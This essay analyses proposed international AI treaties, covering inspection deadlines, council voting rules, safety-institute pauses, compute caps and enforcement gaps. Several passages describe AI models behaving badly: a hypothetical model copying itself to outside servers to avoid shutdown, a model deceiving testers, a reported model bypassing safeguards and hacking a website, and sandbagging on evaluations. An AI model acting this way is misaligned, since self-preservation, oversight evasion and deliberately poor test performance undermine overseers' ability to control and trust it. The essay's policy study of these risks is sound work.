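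The size of the cluster also helps the accuser. The same run would take 16 years on a thousand chips but could finish in two months on 100,000. Satellites might miss the smaller cluster, but Scher and colleagues consider clusters of the larger kind hard to hide. An undeclared cluster is already a breach, so the accuser doesn't have to wait for training to start. If satellites spotted the building under construction, the whole procedure could be over before anyone switched on the chips.

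This defence of the timetable depends on where the danger begins, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows. It also depends on the research restrictions slowing algorithmic progress. If algorithms went on improving threefold a year, then after two years a model that once took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 5.6 × 10²⁵, and 100,000 H100s would finish it in six and a half days, hardly longer than the minimum time from complaint to inspection. A violator could also start with a powerful existing model and train it further, and then the 58 days would be a poor guide to how much time was left.

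### The missing deadlines

Neither draft's article on inspections sets a deadline for the council to approve or reject an inspection. Article III of the MIRI book draft may partly fill this gap, since it provides for a vote if the council has not reached consensus after 24 hours. If that rule covers inspections, inspectors could enter a site seven days after the original complaint. But the rule refers to accepting or rejecting "changes", which fits a new training threshold better than an inspection.

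The MIRI agreement has no such rule. If the United States and China disagree about an inspection, they can discuss it indefinitely, and no inspection takes place in the meantime.

The drafts also don't specify how long inspectors may stay, when they must report, or when the council must rule on whether a party has broken its obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no deadline for the ruling either, but it has more safeguards against delay. Its council must review the inspectors' report as soon as they present it, and the council's deliberations may not hold up the inspection. If a state still has doubts 60 days after asking the council for a clarification, it can request a special session of all member states. The MIRI book draft also has a conference of all members, but Article XI doesn't give a dissatisfied complainant a way to bring a case to that conference.

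These omissions undermine the drafters' reason for setting short deadlines. They write in both the agreement and the notes on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that they want the process to be fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before resorting to force. They halved the Convention's ten-day limit for clarifications and think even five days may be too long. Yet a government that suspected a 100,000-chip training run would know when the accused had to reply, but not when the council would rule or whether it would rule at all.

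Cutting the five days to two or three would therefore achieve less than changing the default. If the drafters adopted the Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it within 12 hours, and kept their own rule of access within 24 hours, inspectors could enter a site 36 hours after a request. By then, even a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have completed less than 3% of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

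## Decision by a council of states

Both MIRI drafts give the Executive Council the job of deciding, after an inspection, whether the facts amount to a breach. A party needs "credible evidence" before it uses force under Article XII, but neither draft sets a standard of proof for a finding of breach. The drafts also give the accused state no right to address the council or to receive written reasons. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who sits on the council and how its members vote.

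### Fifteen members and a majority

The council in the MIRI book draft consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the conference of all member states for two-year terms, with the elected seats shared out by region. Each member has one vote. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes a two-thirds vote, as does allowing a medical or other safe project to exceed the training limit. "All other decisions", presumably including findings of breach, take a majority. On that reading, with all fifteen members present, a finding of breach would take eight votes, even against a nuclear power, while dismissing the Director-General would take ten.

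As with inspections, the decision might need fewer than eight votes, because the quorum is ten and the draft doesn't specify whether it requires a majority of all members or only of those present.

| Majority of | Votes needed if 10 attend | Votes needed if 15 attend |
|---|---|---|
| All council members | 8 | 8 |
| Members present | 6 | 8 |
| Members voting, if four abstain | 4 | 6 |

According to the notes on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, the voting procedures follow the Statute of the IAEA. The Statute has the same two-thirds quorum and requires a majority of members "present and voting", which in UN practice excludes abstentions. The lowest row may therefore be closest to what the drafters intended, although all members would probably attend a vote on a charge against a major power. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. Its council decides matters of substance by two thirds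 of all its members, however many attend, which would be ten votes in a council of fifteen.

The five permanent members have no veto, and together they are three votes short of the required eight. They also could not prevent a vote by walking out, because the ten elected members are exactly enough for a quorum. But if one elected member left with them, the council could not act.

The book draft does not require an accused member to abstain, but in a full council this hardly matters, because a majority is eight votes whether all fifteen members vote or only the other fourteen do.

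The 24-hour rule in Article III, which ends in a majority vote of those present and voting, could prevent long delays here too. It covers "matters of substance", which surely include a finding of breach. But the rule is in the paragraph on the Technical Secretariat, right after the clause on emergency changes to training limits. It also refers to "changes", which describes a finding as poorly as it describes an inspection, because neither changes any rule.

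The Chemical Weapons Convention has a very similar rule for its conference of member states, but that rule applies to matters of substance generally and ends in a two-thirds vote. The drafters may have borrowed a general rule and placed it in a narrow provision without meaning to limit it. If the draft's rule covers findings of breach, the council has a day to seek agreement before it must vote, and absent members are not counted. If it doesn't, a majority can still find a breach, but the council doesn't have to hold a vote.

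### Two members and consensus

The MIRI agreement's Executive Council has two members, the United States and China, and "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus". The agreement doesn't define "proactive", but the drafters probably meant to separate decisions to act from vetoes, which one member can cast alone. A government might argue that a ruling on someone else's complaint is reactive and so doesn't need consensus, but then the agreement would have no voting rule for such rulings. On the natural reading, the council can't find either country in breach unless that country agrees.

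In diplomacy, consensus usually means that nobody objects, so a government accused of a breach could conceivably let the finding pass without endorsing it. (MIRI's summary refers to "unanimous consensus", which may require more.) The government might accept the finding to show good faith if a private company had trained the forbidden model without its knowledge, but it would have little reason to do so if it was running the project itself.

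Requiring the accused member to abstain would stop it from judging its own case, but this would not work on a council of two because the accuser would then decide alone. The UN Charter has such a rule for Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes. If the accuser also had to abstain, nobody would be left to decide. The council would need at least three members to have one that was not involved. Adding members under the present voting rule, however, would make a finding harder to reach, since each new member would have a veto. If Britain and France joined, a finding against China would need the consent of all four governments, including China's.

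The council can find that a third country has broken the rules if the United States and China agree, even if every other party disagrees. If the two disagree, there is no finding. A close ally of either power is therefore fairly safe from a finding, but a country without an ally on the council lacks that protection. MIRI writes that the council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, which could be true of a dispute between two smaller states but not of one between the council's own members.

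Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent for leaving verification to the parties themselves. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014, Russia denied the charge, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The United States withdrew in 2019, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. The treaty had lasted three decades before the American withdrawal, so two rivals can benefit a lot from an agreement even if nobody has the authority to rule on violations. But the final dispute lasted five years, and a very large training run could finish in two months.

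### What the technical body can do alone

The expert staff can pause some training without any finding of breach, even if the run has complied with every rule. If monitoring of a declared run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", Article IV of both drafts allows an order to pause that run or a whole class of runs until the technical body considers it safe to continue. This is probably the quickest response in either draft because it needs no complaint or prior vote, but it does not work against a hidden site.

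The book draft gives this power to the International Superintelligence Agency as a whole, which includes the council, the conference and the staff. The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It* website suggest that the staff would exercise it, because the drafters wanted the technical body to be able to act quickly under the council's oversight. The MIRI agreement gives it to the Coalition Technical Body, but any council member can veto that body's decisions.

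Either country's inspectors can block a run above the reporting threshold by withholding approval before it starts. Once the run has started, pausing it requires an order that either country can veto. If a Chinese laboratory's model began to deceive its testers halfway through an approved run, the American inspectors could not stop the run themselves, and China could veto a pause order. The drafters could correct this by letting inspectors withdraw their approval during a run.

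Under the MIRI agreement, if the technical body refuses a run for lack of access to the training data, a single council member could veto that refusal, although the other country's inspectors could still withhold their approval. The staff can recommend a solution to a dispute if the council asks for one. Both technical bodies have a Legal and Compliance division, which would be the obvious place to prepare a case, but neither draft describes the division's duties.

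One clause in the book draft comes close to letting the agency find breaches without going through Article XI. Information about declared training runs stays confidential unless the agency "determines that the declared training violates the Treaty", in which case it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. The draft doesn't specify what happens if the agency, the council and the member states reach different conclusions. The clause would at least give small countries the evidence, whereas the MIRI agreement requires its technical body to share such information only with the United States and China.

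The agreement also makes the technical body depend on both powers. They jointly appoint the Director-General and adopt the budget, and only they are obliged to pay for it. Neither can dismiss a Director-General alone, but either can refuse to agree on a successor or a budget. The United States used a similar veto at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where appointments to the Appellate Body also require consensus. It blocked new members until, in December 2019, the body had too few to hear appeals in trade disputes.

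### No court and no appeal

The book draft has a Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year and in which every member state has one vote. Its tasks include considering "compliance matters reported by the Executive Council", but the council decides what to report, and the draft has no provision for the conference to overturn a finding. The conference has some indirect influence because it elects half of the council's ten non-permanent members each year. If most states thought a finding was absurd, they could vote out some of the governments that had supported it, but the finding would stand.

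Under the MIRI agreement, all parties meet only for a review conference every three years. That conference assesses how the agreement is working and has no role in individual cases.

Both drafts mention the International Court of Justice in their notes, which explain that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may refer a dispute to the Court if both sides consent. Neither draft includes a similar clause in its articles. The United States and China do not accept the Court's general jurisdiction, so a treaty without its own clause on the Court would give a third state no way to bring either of them before it.

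A court would be too slow to stop a training run, since its judgments usually take years. That is a good reason to keep a finding in force during an appeal, but it doesn't explain the lack of any later review. A state that had given up thousands of chips after a mistaken finding would still want them back two years later. The book draft lets a party appeal to the director or the council if the agency takes too long to review a proposed training run, but not if the council finds that the party has violated the treaty.

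### The argument for two powers

MIRI moved towards the two-power council within a few months. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* proposed an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The book draft created such a body, but its notes mentioned a treaty between the United States and China as an alternative. By November, MIRI had adopted that alternative in the agreement.

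The main argument rests on the power of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These two governments can therefore stop most of the dangerous work themselves, and no agreement can succeed without them. The drafters expect powerful states to join only if membership suits their interests. The United States might never sign a treaty that let eight other governments condemn it.

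The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It* website add that a central agency requires a lot of trust. Governments might refuse to give it so much authority, or suspect that its strongest members controlled it. Under the agreement, each power can rely on its own intelligence services to check the other. Scher and colleagues wrote when they announced the agreement that they do not expect the participants to "blindly trust each other". Requiring consensus also prevents either power from relaxing the limits without the other.

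David Abecassis, who co-wrote the agreement, compares it to a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why a court might seem unnecessary, since allies don't usually put one another on trial. But wartime allies mostly have to watch an enemy outside the alliance, while the two members that run this coalition are also the ones most capable of building superintelligence.

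A small council can act quickly when its members agree, for instance on lowering a training limit, but not when one of them is accused of a violation. Either member of the two-member council can block a ruling against itself by voting no, while a member of the fifteen-member council would need the support of other states. The two powers might also prefer to overlook each other's violations, which would leave other parties unable to get a ruling against either.

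The other parties have little say in the rules, either. The council can amend the agreement by its own consensus. It must send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation and consider their recommendations, but it doesn't have to adopt any. It may invite states of its choice to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they have no vote. The United States and China could thus agree to exempt their own laboratories from a limit that continued to bind everyone else. Under the book draft, by contrast, an amendment fails if any party votes against it.

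Scher and colleagues leave the council's membership open to negotiation and expect that countries with particular leverage over AI may join. Public discussion of the agreement seems to have focused on how long a halt should last and whether to ban research, with little attention to how the council would rule on a breach. The announcement promised a comparison with other international arrangements. MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the two-member council and the consensus rule but doesn't discuss what happens when one member accuses the other.

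Trade law has dealt with a similar problem. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, a panel's ruling took effect only if the member states adopted it by consensus, so the losing state could block it. The WTO, which replaced that system in 1995, reversed the rule, and a panel's ruling now stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it or the loser appeals. (The loser can therefore still stall a case by appealing to the Appellate Body that no longer functions, which is one argument for keeping any appeal separate from the finding.)

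A similar rule could work in the MIRI agreement. The technical body would decide factual questions, such as whether a cluster was undeclared or a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and its answer would stand unless the United States and China both rejected it. The drafters would have to exclude these findings from the individual veto. Each power could still block the council's response, so it would give up less than under the book draft. An official finding might still matter if Finke is right that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, which would suffer if a body it had helped to create announced that it had cheated.

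## A halt ordered by AI safety institutes

In the MIRI drafts, a case begins when one government suspects another of breaking a rule. Under the conditional treaty, a government may have to stop a training run that has broken no rule if AI safety institutes examine the model and judge it too dangerous. The provisions Scholefield and colleagues list are fairly specific about how to examine a model but omit most of what would happen afterwards.

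### From threshold to pause

The institutes would set the amount of training computation that brings a model under oversight and could add other criteria. Scholefield and colleagues don't suggest a number. The proposals they review range from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference. Ideally the treaty would cover both military and civilian models. It would make no exception for an international laboratory of the kind Bilge proposed.

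Crossing the threshold is legal, unlike exceeding MIRI's fixed limits, but the developer must then accept audits. Institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers would have "grey or white box access", meaning access to some or all of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and risk governance. The institutes might also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. The list doesn't specify what happens to a company that fails the security or governance audit, since the duty to pause depends only on the risk the model poses.

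The clause on pauses is ambiguous about the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which suggests that the developer has to persuade them. But the duty to pause arises only if they "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk". Inconclusive tests would neither convince the institutes that the model is safe nor let them determine that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that earlier writers disagree about who has the burden. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply evidence of safety, while the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show danger. Inconclusive results would probably be common, so the drafters need to decide which side has to prove its case.

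The TIME essay gives 0.002% a year as an example of an acceptable risk. To show with 95% confidence that a model's risk is below that level, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control, added up over all copies. The developer would have to rely on argument rather than observation. The 2025 paper doesn't repeat the figure, but a footnote cites an American goal of keeping the risk of reactor core damage below 0.01% a year, a limit five times as high.

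The halt is also narrower in the paper than in the TIME essay. In the essay, signatories would "halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping control. In the paper, they would pause only the model that the institutes have found dangerous. Under the paper's version, a competitor two months behind could continue until its own model failed the tests.

### Danger without a breach

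Suppose a company declares its run, gives the testers full access and passes its security audit. Nine weeks into training, the testers find that the model tries to copy itself to outside servers when it expects to be shut down. The company and its government have kept every promise so far. The government would commit a breach only if it then let the training continue. (Hiding the run or refusing the audits would also be breaches, but an inspector could establish either without knowing whether the model was dangerous.)

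Chip registers, satellite images and power records can help to show that someone exceeded a fixed training limit. They are of almost no use in judging whether a model would deceive its operators, so to decide whether to order a pause, the institutes need access that only the developer or its government can give. Once they have ordered a pause, the question of whether training continued is again a factual one.

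The institutes can also report a danger without accusing anybody of wrongdoing, so a government can accept the finding without admitting any. Engineers may be more willing to show testers an alarming result if it can't become evidence against their employer. But a halted company still loses time to its competitors, and Scholefield and colleagues propose no compensation, so the company has a reason to schedule tests early, before a dangerous ability appears.

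Deciding whether a training run is dangerous is usually more urgent than deciding whether it breaches the treaty, because the model may become more capable while officials deliberate. That is a reason to allow quick, provisional pauses on incomplete evidence. A finding of breach can lead to penalties, so it should require a higher standard of proof, and it can take longer if the training has already stopped. The paper sets no standard of proof for either decision.

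### When two institutes disagree

According to the paper's abstract, the international network of AI safety institutes (AISIs) would have "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". The provisions refer only to what "AISIs" determine, and they contain no voting rule, tie-break or appeal. It is therefore unclear what would happen if the American and British institutes tested the same American model and only the American institute judged the risk acceptable.

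The closest thing to an answer is a remark in the literature review that institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. Scholefield and colleagues, citing other researchers, explain that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. If the home institute's result counts, the American finding prevails and training continues, but each government's testers would then be judging that government's most valuable models, including military ones. The TIME essay recommends the institutes because they are public bodies, independent of the mostly private laboratories, but they are not independent of the governments that fund them.

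If instead every institute has to be convinced that the run is safe, the British finding is enough to stop it. This rule is safer, but it would also let a Chinese institute hold up an American company's best model, or an American institute hold up a Chinese company's, whether by mistake or on purpose.

The choice of rule matters more as the network grows. The table assumes seven institutes, the number Scholefield and colleagues list for early 2025. Each has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of judging a safe one dangerous, and their errors are independent. The percentages are invented for illustration.

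| Findings needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of seven | Over 99.9% | 30% |
| Four of seven | 97% | 0.02% |
| All seven | 21% | Almost zero |

A majority rule looks best here, but real institutes would tend to miss the same things because they share methods and staff. With only two institutes, a majority means both, so the British finding alone would not be enough to order a halt.

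The paper also doesn't settle whether the company may train the model while the institutes disagree. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 58 days on 100,000 H100s, so if the institutes took 30 days to resolve their disagreement, the company could complete more than half of the run in that time.

The drafters could let any one institute impose a two-week pause while the others repeat its tests. The pause would lapse unless a majority confirmed it. The cost would be tolerable. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If they last four years, two idle weeks would waste roughly $30 million of that, or less if the owner can use the chips for something else.

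### Enforcing a pause

Scholefield and colleagues write that member states "bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", including the duty to pause a model. The institutes can therefore order a pause, but governments have to carry it out. The paper includes no procedure for complaining about a government that refuses, no body to rule on the complaint and no penalty. It calls trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives for an agreement, but neither is in its list of provisions, so a state that ignored a pause would not lose them under the treaty.

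The recommendations on verification are more detailed. Governments would track chip sales through customs and financial records, look for data centres and unusual power use, and conduct routine or challenge inspections. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and report how much computing power those customers use. The paper suggests that an international institution might conduct the inspections to reduce suspicion between states. It doesn't specify who could request an inspection or how quickly inspectors must be let in.

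Most of these methods are better suited to finding chips than to checking a pause. A data centre that stops training one model can run another, and its power use may hardly change. Inspectors need to know what the chips are computing to confirm that the forbidden run hasn't resumed. Devices built into the chips might eventually show this, but Scholefield and colleagues rank hardware-based verification as the least feasible of their four categories. Customs and financial intelligence, which they consider the most feasible, can't distinguish one training run from another.

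The TIME essay argues that once the most powerful countries had signed, checking one another would be in their interest. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how they would do it. When the paper appeared, its co-author Otto (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, listed possible follow-up research on wider social risks and on defending against hostile AI, but not on disputes between institutes.

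### The institutes in late 2026

The American and British institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names since the TIME essay. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Both still test frontier models, but neither can order a company to stop training.

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the British institute "is not a regulator". The institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to models before release nor any action when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants a separate regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and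 Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the institute would supply technical evidence. The conditional treaty gives both roles to the institutes, but elected politicians may not want to delegate the decision about acceptable risk.

In October the British government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on AI-related cyber incidents, with details to follow in secondary legislation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes the powers as broad and says the government could inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. These powers would belong to the government, not the institute. A month after the amendment was proposed, the committee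 still listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among the gaps in British law.

In the United States, CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary scheme under which the government may get up to 30 days with a model before release. Most of the model's training is over by then. The order disclaims any power to require a licence or advance clearance, and the National Security Agency will run the classified tests that decide which models it covers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A foreign institute could hardly recognise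 the results of these tests if it wasn't allowed to see them.

In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software company Black Duck, called voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. If he is right, the United States would need new legislation before it could reliably carry out a pause under the conditional treaty, even if it had signed.

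The two institutes might never disagree, because one of them might not have access to the model. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models until the British institute resumed its work in October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A treaty that relies on a network of testers would have to guarantee their access even when relations between governments are poor.

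China is the other essential member. The TIME essay refers to a Chinese institute, but Scholefield and colleagues report that China had no official national one and name five organisations that together did similar work. One of these, Shanghai AI Lab, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. This is mildly encouraging, although testers who agree about what a model does can still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

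The European Union comes closer to having the power to order a halt. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market and fine the company if it refuses. That could make a dangerous model less profitable, but would not stop a laboratory in California from training one.

### Whether the condition would be met in time

The Observatory mainly argues that governments will accept a conditional duty sooner than an immediate ban. The TIME essay builds on "if-then commitments", in which developers promise in advance what they will do if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments in *Science*. In November 2024 the essay judged all existing AI to be far from the point where humans would lose control of it, so signing would have stopped nothing at first.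 AI for a single task, such as climate modelling, would stay exempt. The essay also warned that a breakthrough could lead to human-level AI within a few months of training, less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty. States that had already signed would at least have the audits and inspectors in place.

However, a government that agreed to pause when it had nothing to lose may reconsider once the duty applies, because a model capable enough to alarm the testers is probably also the most valuable one its developer has built. MIRI's researchers think waiting is too dangerous. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concluded that every path it considered carried an unacceptable risk, except one in which countries build the capacity to halt dangerous AI work and then use it. The conditional treaty needs the same capacity, so the disagreement is mostly about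 when to use it.

Waiting is reasonable only if the tests detect danger early enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the results, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might cause harm. Righetti adds that the tests are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. For example, a model that can't answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but the ability to answer them doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. He suggests more convincing experiments, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon with an AI's help. Such a trial might persuade a reluctant government, but it could easily take longer than the 58-day run.

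A model may also cause harm before testing is finished. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The conditional treaty's tests during development are better suited to this problem than the American scheme's 30 days before release, but they would need to be frequent, and the developer would need to contain the model between tests.

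## Violations in the compute-cap treaty and the campaign blueprints

The compute-cap treaty's main limits are amounts of computation, so it does not depend on testers to decide when a model has become too dangerous. Under Article II of Miotti's draft, member states must ban AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers may go ahead if they show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous abilities. The Moratorium Threshold matches MIRI's ceiling, but the Danger Threshold is a tenth of the amount at which the MIRI drafts require a report. One H100 could perform 10²¹ FLOP in about twelve days.

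### What a government promises

A government could keep most of the promises in Article II by passing laws, since it only "undertakes to prohibit" the forbidden systems. If a company secretly trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, its government could answer that it had banned such training, as promised. Article V narrows this gap by requiring "appropriate measures to ensure the enforcement of this treaty". The accuser would then have to show that the measures were not appropriate, which is harder to prove than an amount of computation.

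The ban covers possession as well as training, so it goes further than the MIRI drafts, which do not ban existing models. A student with a copy of gpt-oss-120B would possess a forbidden system, since Scher and colleagues estimate that its training exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft has no exemption for existing models and no transition period. A government would have to outlaw such copies to avoid being in breach on the first day, but it could never find them all.

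The draft's 32-bit definition of a FLOP would also give a violator a legal argument, because large training runs do most of their arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit form. Read literally, the definition would keep a run of 10²⁵ operations under the ceiling if less than a tenth of them were 32-bit. Miotti almost certainly didn't intend this, but the draft has no rule for converting one kind of operation into another.

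Article II also prohibits human-level AI, however little computation went into it. The draft defines this as AI that performs at a human level "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but names no test for it, so two governments could disagree about whether a model qualifies.

### Detecting and halting a run

The most concrete duty in the draft is in Article IV, which requires each state to write at least one emergency plan and test it regularly. The tests should show that the state can quickly detect and halt dangerous development, for example by stopping a training run before it crosses the ceiling or immediately afterwards. Alternatively, a plan may aim to stop a dangerous model from spreading, such as by cutting off the online service through which customers use it. Because the article joins these two aims with "or", a state that had practised only the second might have complied.

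To stop a run in time, officials would have to know almost hour by hour what the largest clusters were computing, because 10,000 H100s can cross the ceiling in 28 hours and 100,000 can do so in three. But Article IV only requires a government to have the capacity to stop a run. A government that watched a forbidden run and didn't use its emergency plan would have to answer under Articles II and V instead. A state also doesn't have to let others watch its tests of the plan. If the drafters added that requirement, the tests would also serve as verification, because each state would see how fast the others could switch off a data centre.

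Under Article V, states must report the size and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware. A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Miotti's co-author posted the text, pointed out that the draft never defines a large concentration. A government that took the phrase to mean 1,000 H100s or more could leave a cluster of 900 out of its report, and that cluster could cross the ceiling in 13 days. The MIRI drafts avoid this problem by setting a number.

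The reports go to "relevant international authorities", which do not exist yet. Article VI commits states to negotiate in good faith on an agency that would verify compliance, and Article V commits them to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators to work inside their borders. Until those negotiations finish, no inspector has a right to enter a building. A state would break these commitments only by refusing to negotiate seriously, so a government could delay by attending every meeting and objecting to every proposed text.

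Member states would review the thresholds every year in Geneva until the agency took over, but the draft has no voting rule for changing them. A single state could presumably block a reduction by withholding its consent, even as better algorithms made models below the ceiling more capable.

### Who may accuse and who decides

A member state that has evidence of a violation must report it. This is stricter than the MIRI drafts, which allow a party to complain but don't require it to. Article VIII doesn't specify who should receive the report. Article II names the UN Security Council, but only for suspicions about "an individual or group", which fits a rogue company better than a government.

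The Security Council can impose sanctions if it finds a threat to peace, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a decision. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also allows states to take complaints to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation. A complaint can therefore fail before anyone has examined the evidence, whatever its merits.

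Miotti's sentence on disputes nearly repeats a clause of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The states concerned must agree on the method, so an accused state can refuse arbitration. The nuclear treaty also lets the meeting of member states offer its help and recommend a time limit, but Miotti's draft has no such provision. The draft's yearly conference may review how the treaty is working, but the draft does not give it the power to rule on a case.

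The draft gives nobody the job of deciding whether a state has breached the treaty, sets no deadline for that decision, and lists no sanctions. Under general international law, each state would judge for itself whether another had breached the treaty, and would be in the wrong if it retaliated on bad evidence.

Whistleblowers would have little protection. The draft defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the state where the dangerous work is happening or to a trusted international agency. For an engineer on a secret government project, the definition would cover only reports to the government running the project or to an agency that does not exist yet. It would not cover a report to another country's embassy.

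The LessWrong reader also asked what the promise to negotiate an end to the AI arms race would entail, and suspected that the promise to share the benefits of safe AI might deter some countries. Both promises are so vague that it would be hard to catch a state breaking them. Miotti's co-author had already invited others to strengthen the treaty and describe the limits in more detail.

### Exempting an international laboratory

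The same reader approved of the treaty leaving out the multinational consortium that Miotti and Wasil had elsewhere exempted from the limit. If the limit is low enough to be safe, the reader argued, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects, and if it isn't, the consortium's models could escape control as easily as anyone else's. A rule without exceptions is also easier to enforce, because no government can defend a forbidden project by claiming to be as careful as the consortium.

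Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation does make such an exception, for its Joint AI Safety Laboratory. The laboratory has a higher limit of its own, according to Scholefield and colleagues, so a state might violate the treaty by permitting a large run elsewhere, or the laboratory might exceed its own limit. A violation by the laboratory would be awkward to judge because member states would presumably own it together, leaving no single government to accuse, and many of the scientists best qualified to assess the run would probably work there.

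An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, asks for a similar combination of a shared laboratory and limits that fall as algorithms improve. It adds a Compliance Commission "responsible for monitoring treaty compliance". The letter describes the commission only in that line, so it is unclear whether the commission could also find a state in breach or would only collect evidence for someone else.

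### National regulators in A Narrow Path

In its first phase, *A Narrow Path* relies for enforcement on national regulators that license large training runs and are meant to be independent of politicians. According to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, these regulators could shut down a run or a whole project, revoke a licence permanently, dismiss teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

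A company would have good reason to fear such a regulator, but a government that broke its own ban would not, because the regulator would be one of its own offices. Any commission or tribunal that judged governments would come in Phase 1, when the plan turns to international institutions. *Local Detours* objects to this order because the plan doesn't address the risk of a state defecting until the treaty system is in place.

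The critique, written for a June 2025 "red-teaming" sprint where participants looked for weaknesses in the plan, tested the first phase against Chinese politics. Regulators in China rarely act independently of the Communist Party. In 2020, for example, the securities regulator blocked the finance company Ant Group's stock-market launch at the last minute, after its founder's criticism of financial regulation alarmed central authorities. A similar regulator might be harsh towards a laboratory that had annoyed the leadership and lenient towards one that had its support.

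Local officials could also protect a laboratory that brought growth and prestige to their region. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. In another of the author's scenarios, a laboratory trains several models that are each below the computation limit, passes a basic audit and then merges them into a much more capable one.

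The author recommends stronger central control, perhaps with the help of the Party committees already inside technology companies. International bodies could monitor local officials indirectly by supplying them with equipment and training. China's civil nuclear industry is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since the IAEA inspects it alongside two Chinese agencies that also lack political independence. These measures could catch a disobedient company or province, but they would do little if the national leadership had ordered the violation, which the author expects to be the biggest challenge for an ambitious treaty. To reduce that risk, the author wants the treaty to include, from the start, sanctions and trade restrictions for states that defect and access to markets and advanced chips for those that comply.

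Much of this applies outside China. A regulator in Washington would also struggle to stop a classified project that the president wanted, and the author acknowledges that the United States and its leading labs may currently be the greater obstacle. Another participant's entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, which the sprint's host Apart Research published, ran into related problems. Its first phase gives states little incentive to join the treaty, and developers or models might deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging). A reviewer praised the entry for noticing both problems.

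ControlAI helped to host the sprint, so it had invited the criticism. Bilge and Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave feedback on *Local Detours* before publication. *Local Detours* suggests that modest revisions to the plan could deal with some of its weaknesses, including the assumption that regulators will be independent.

### PauseAI's agency and the pause button

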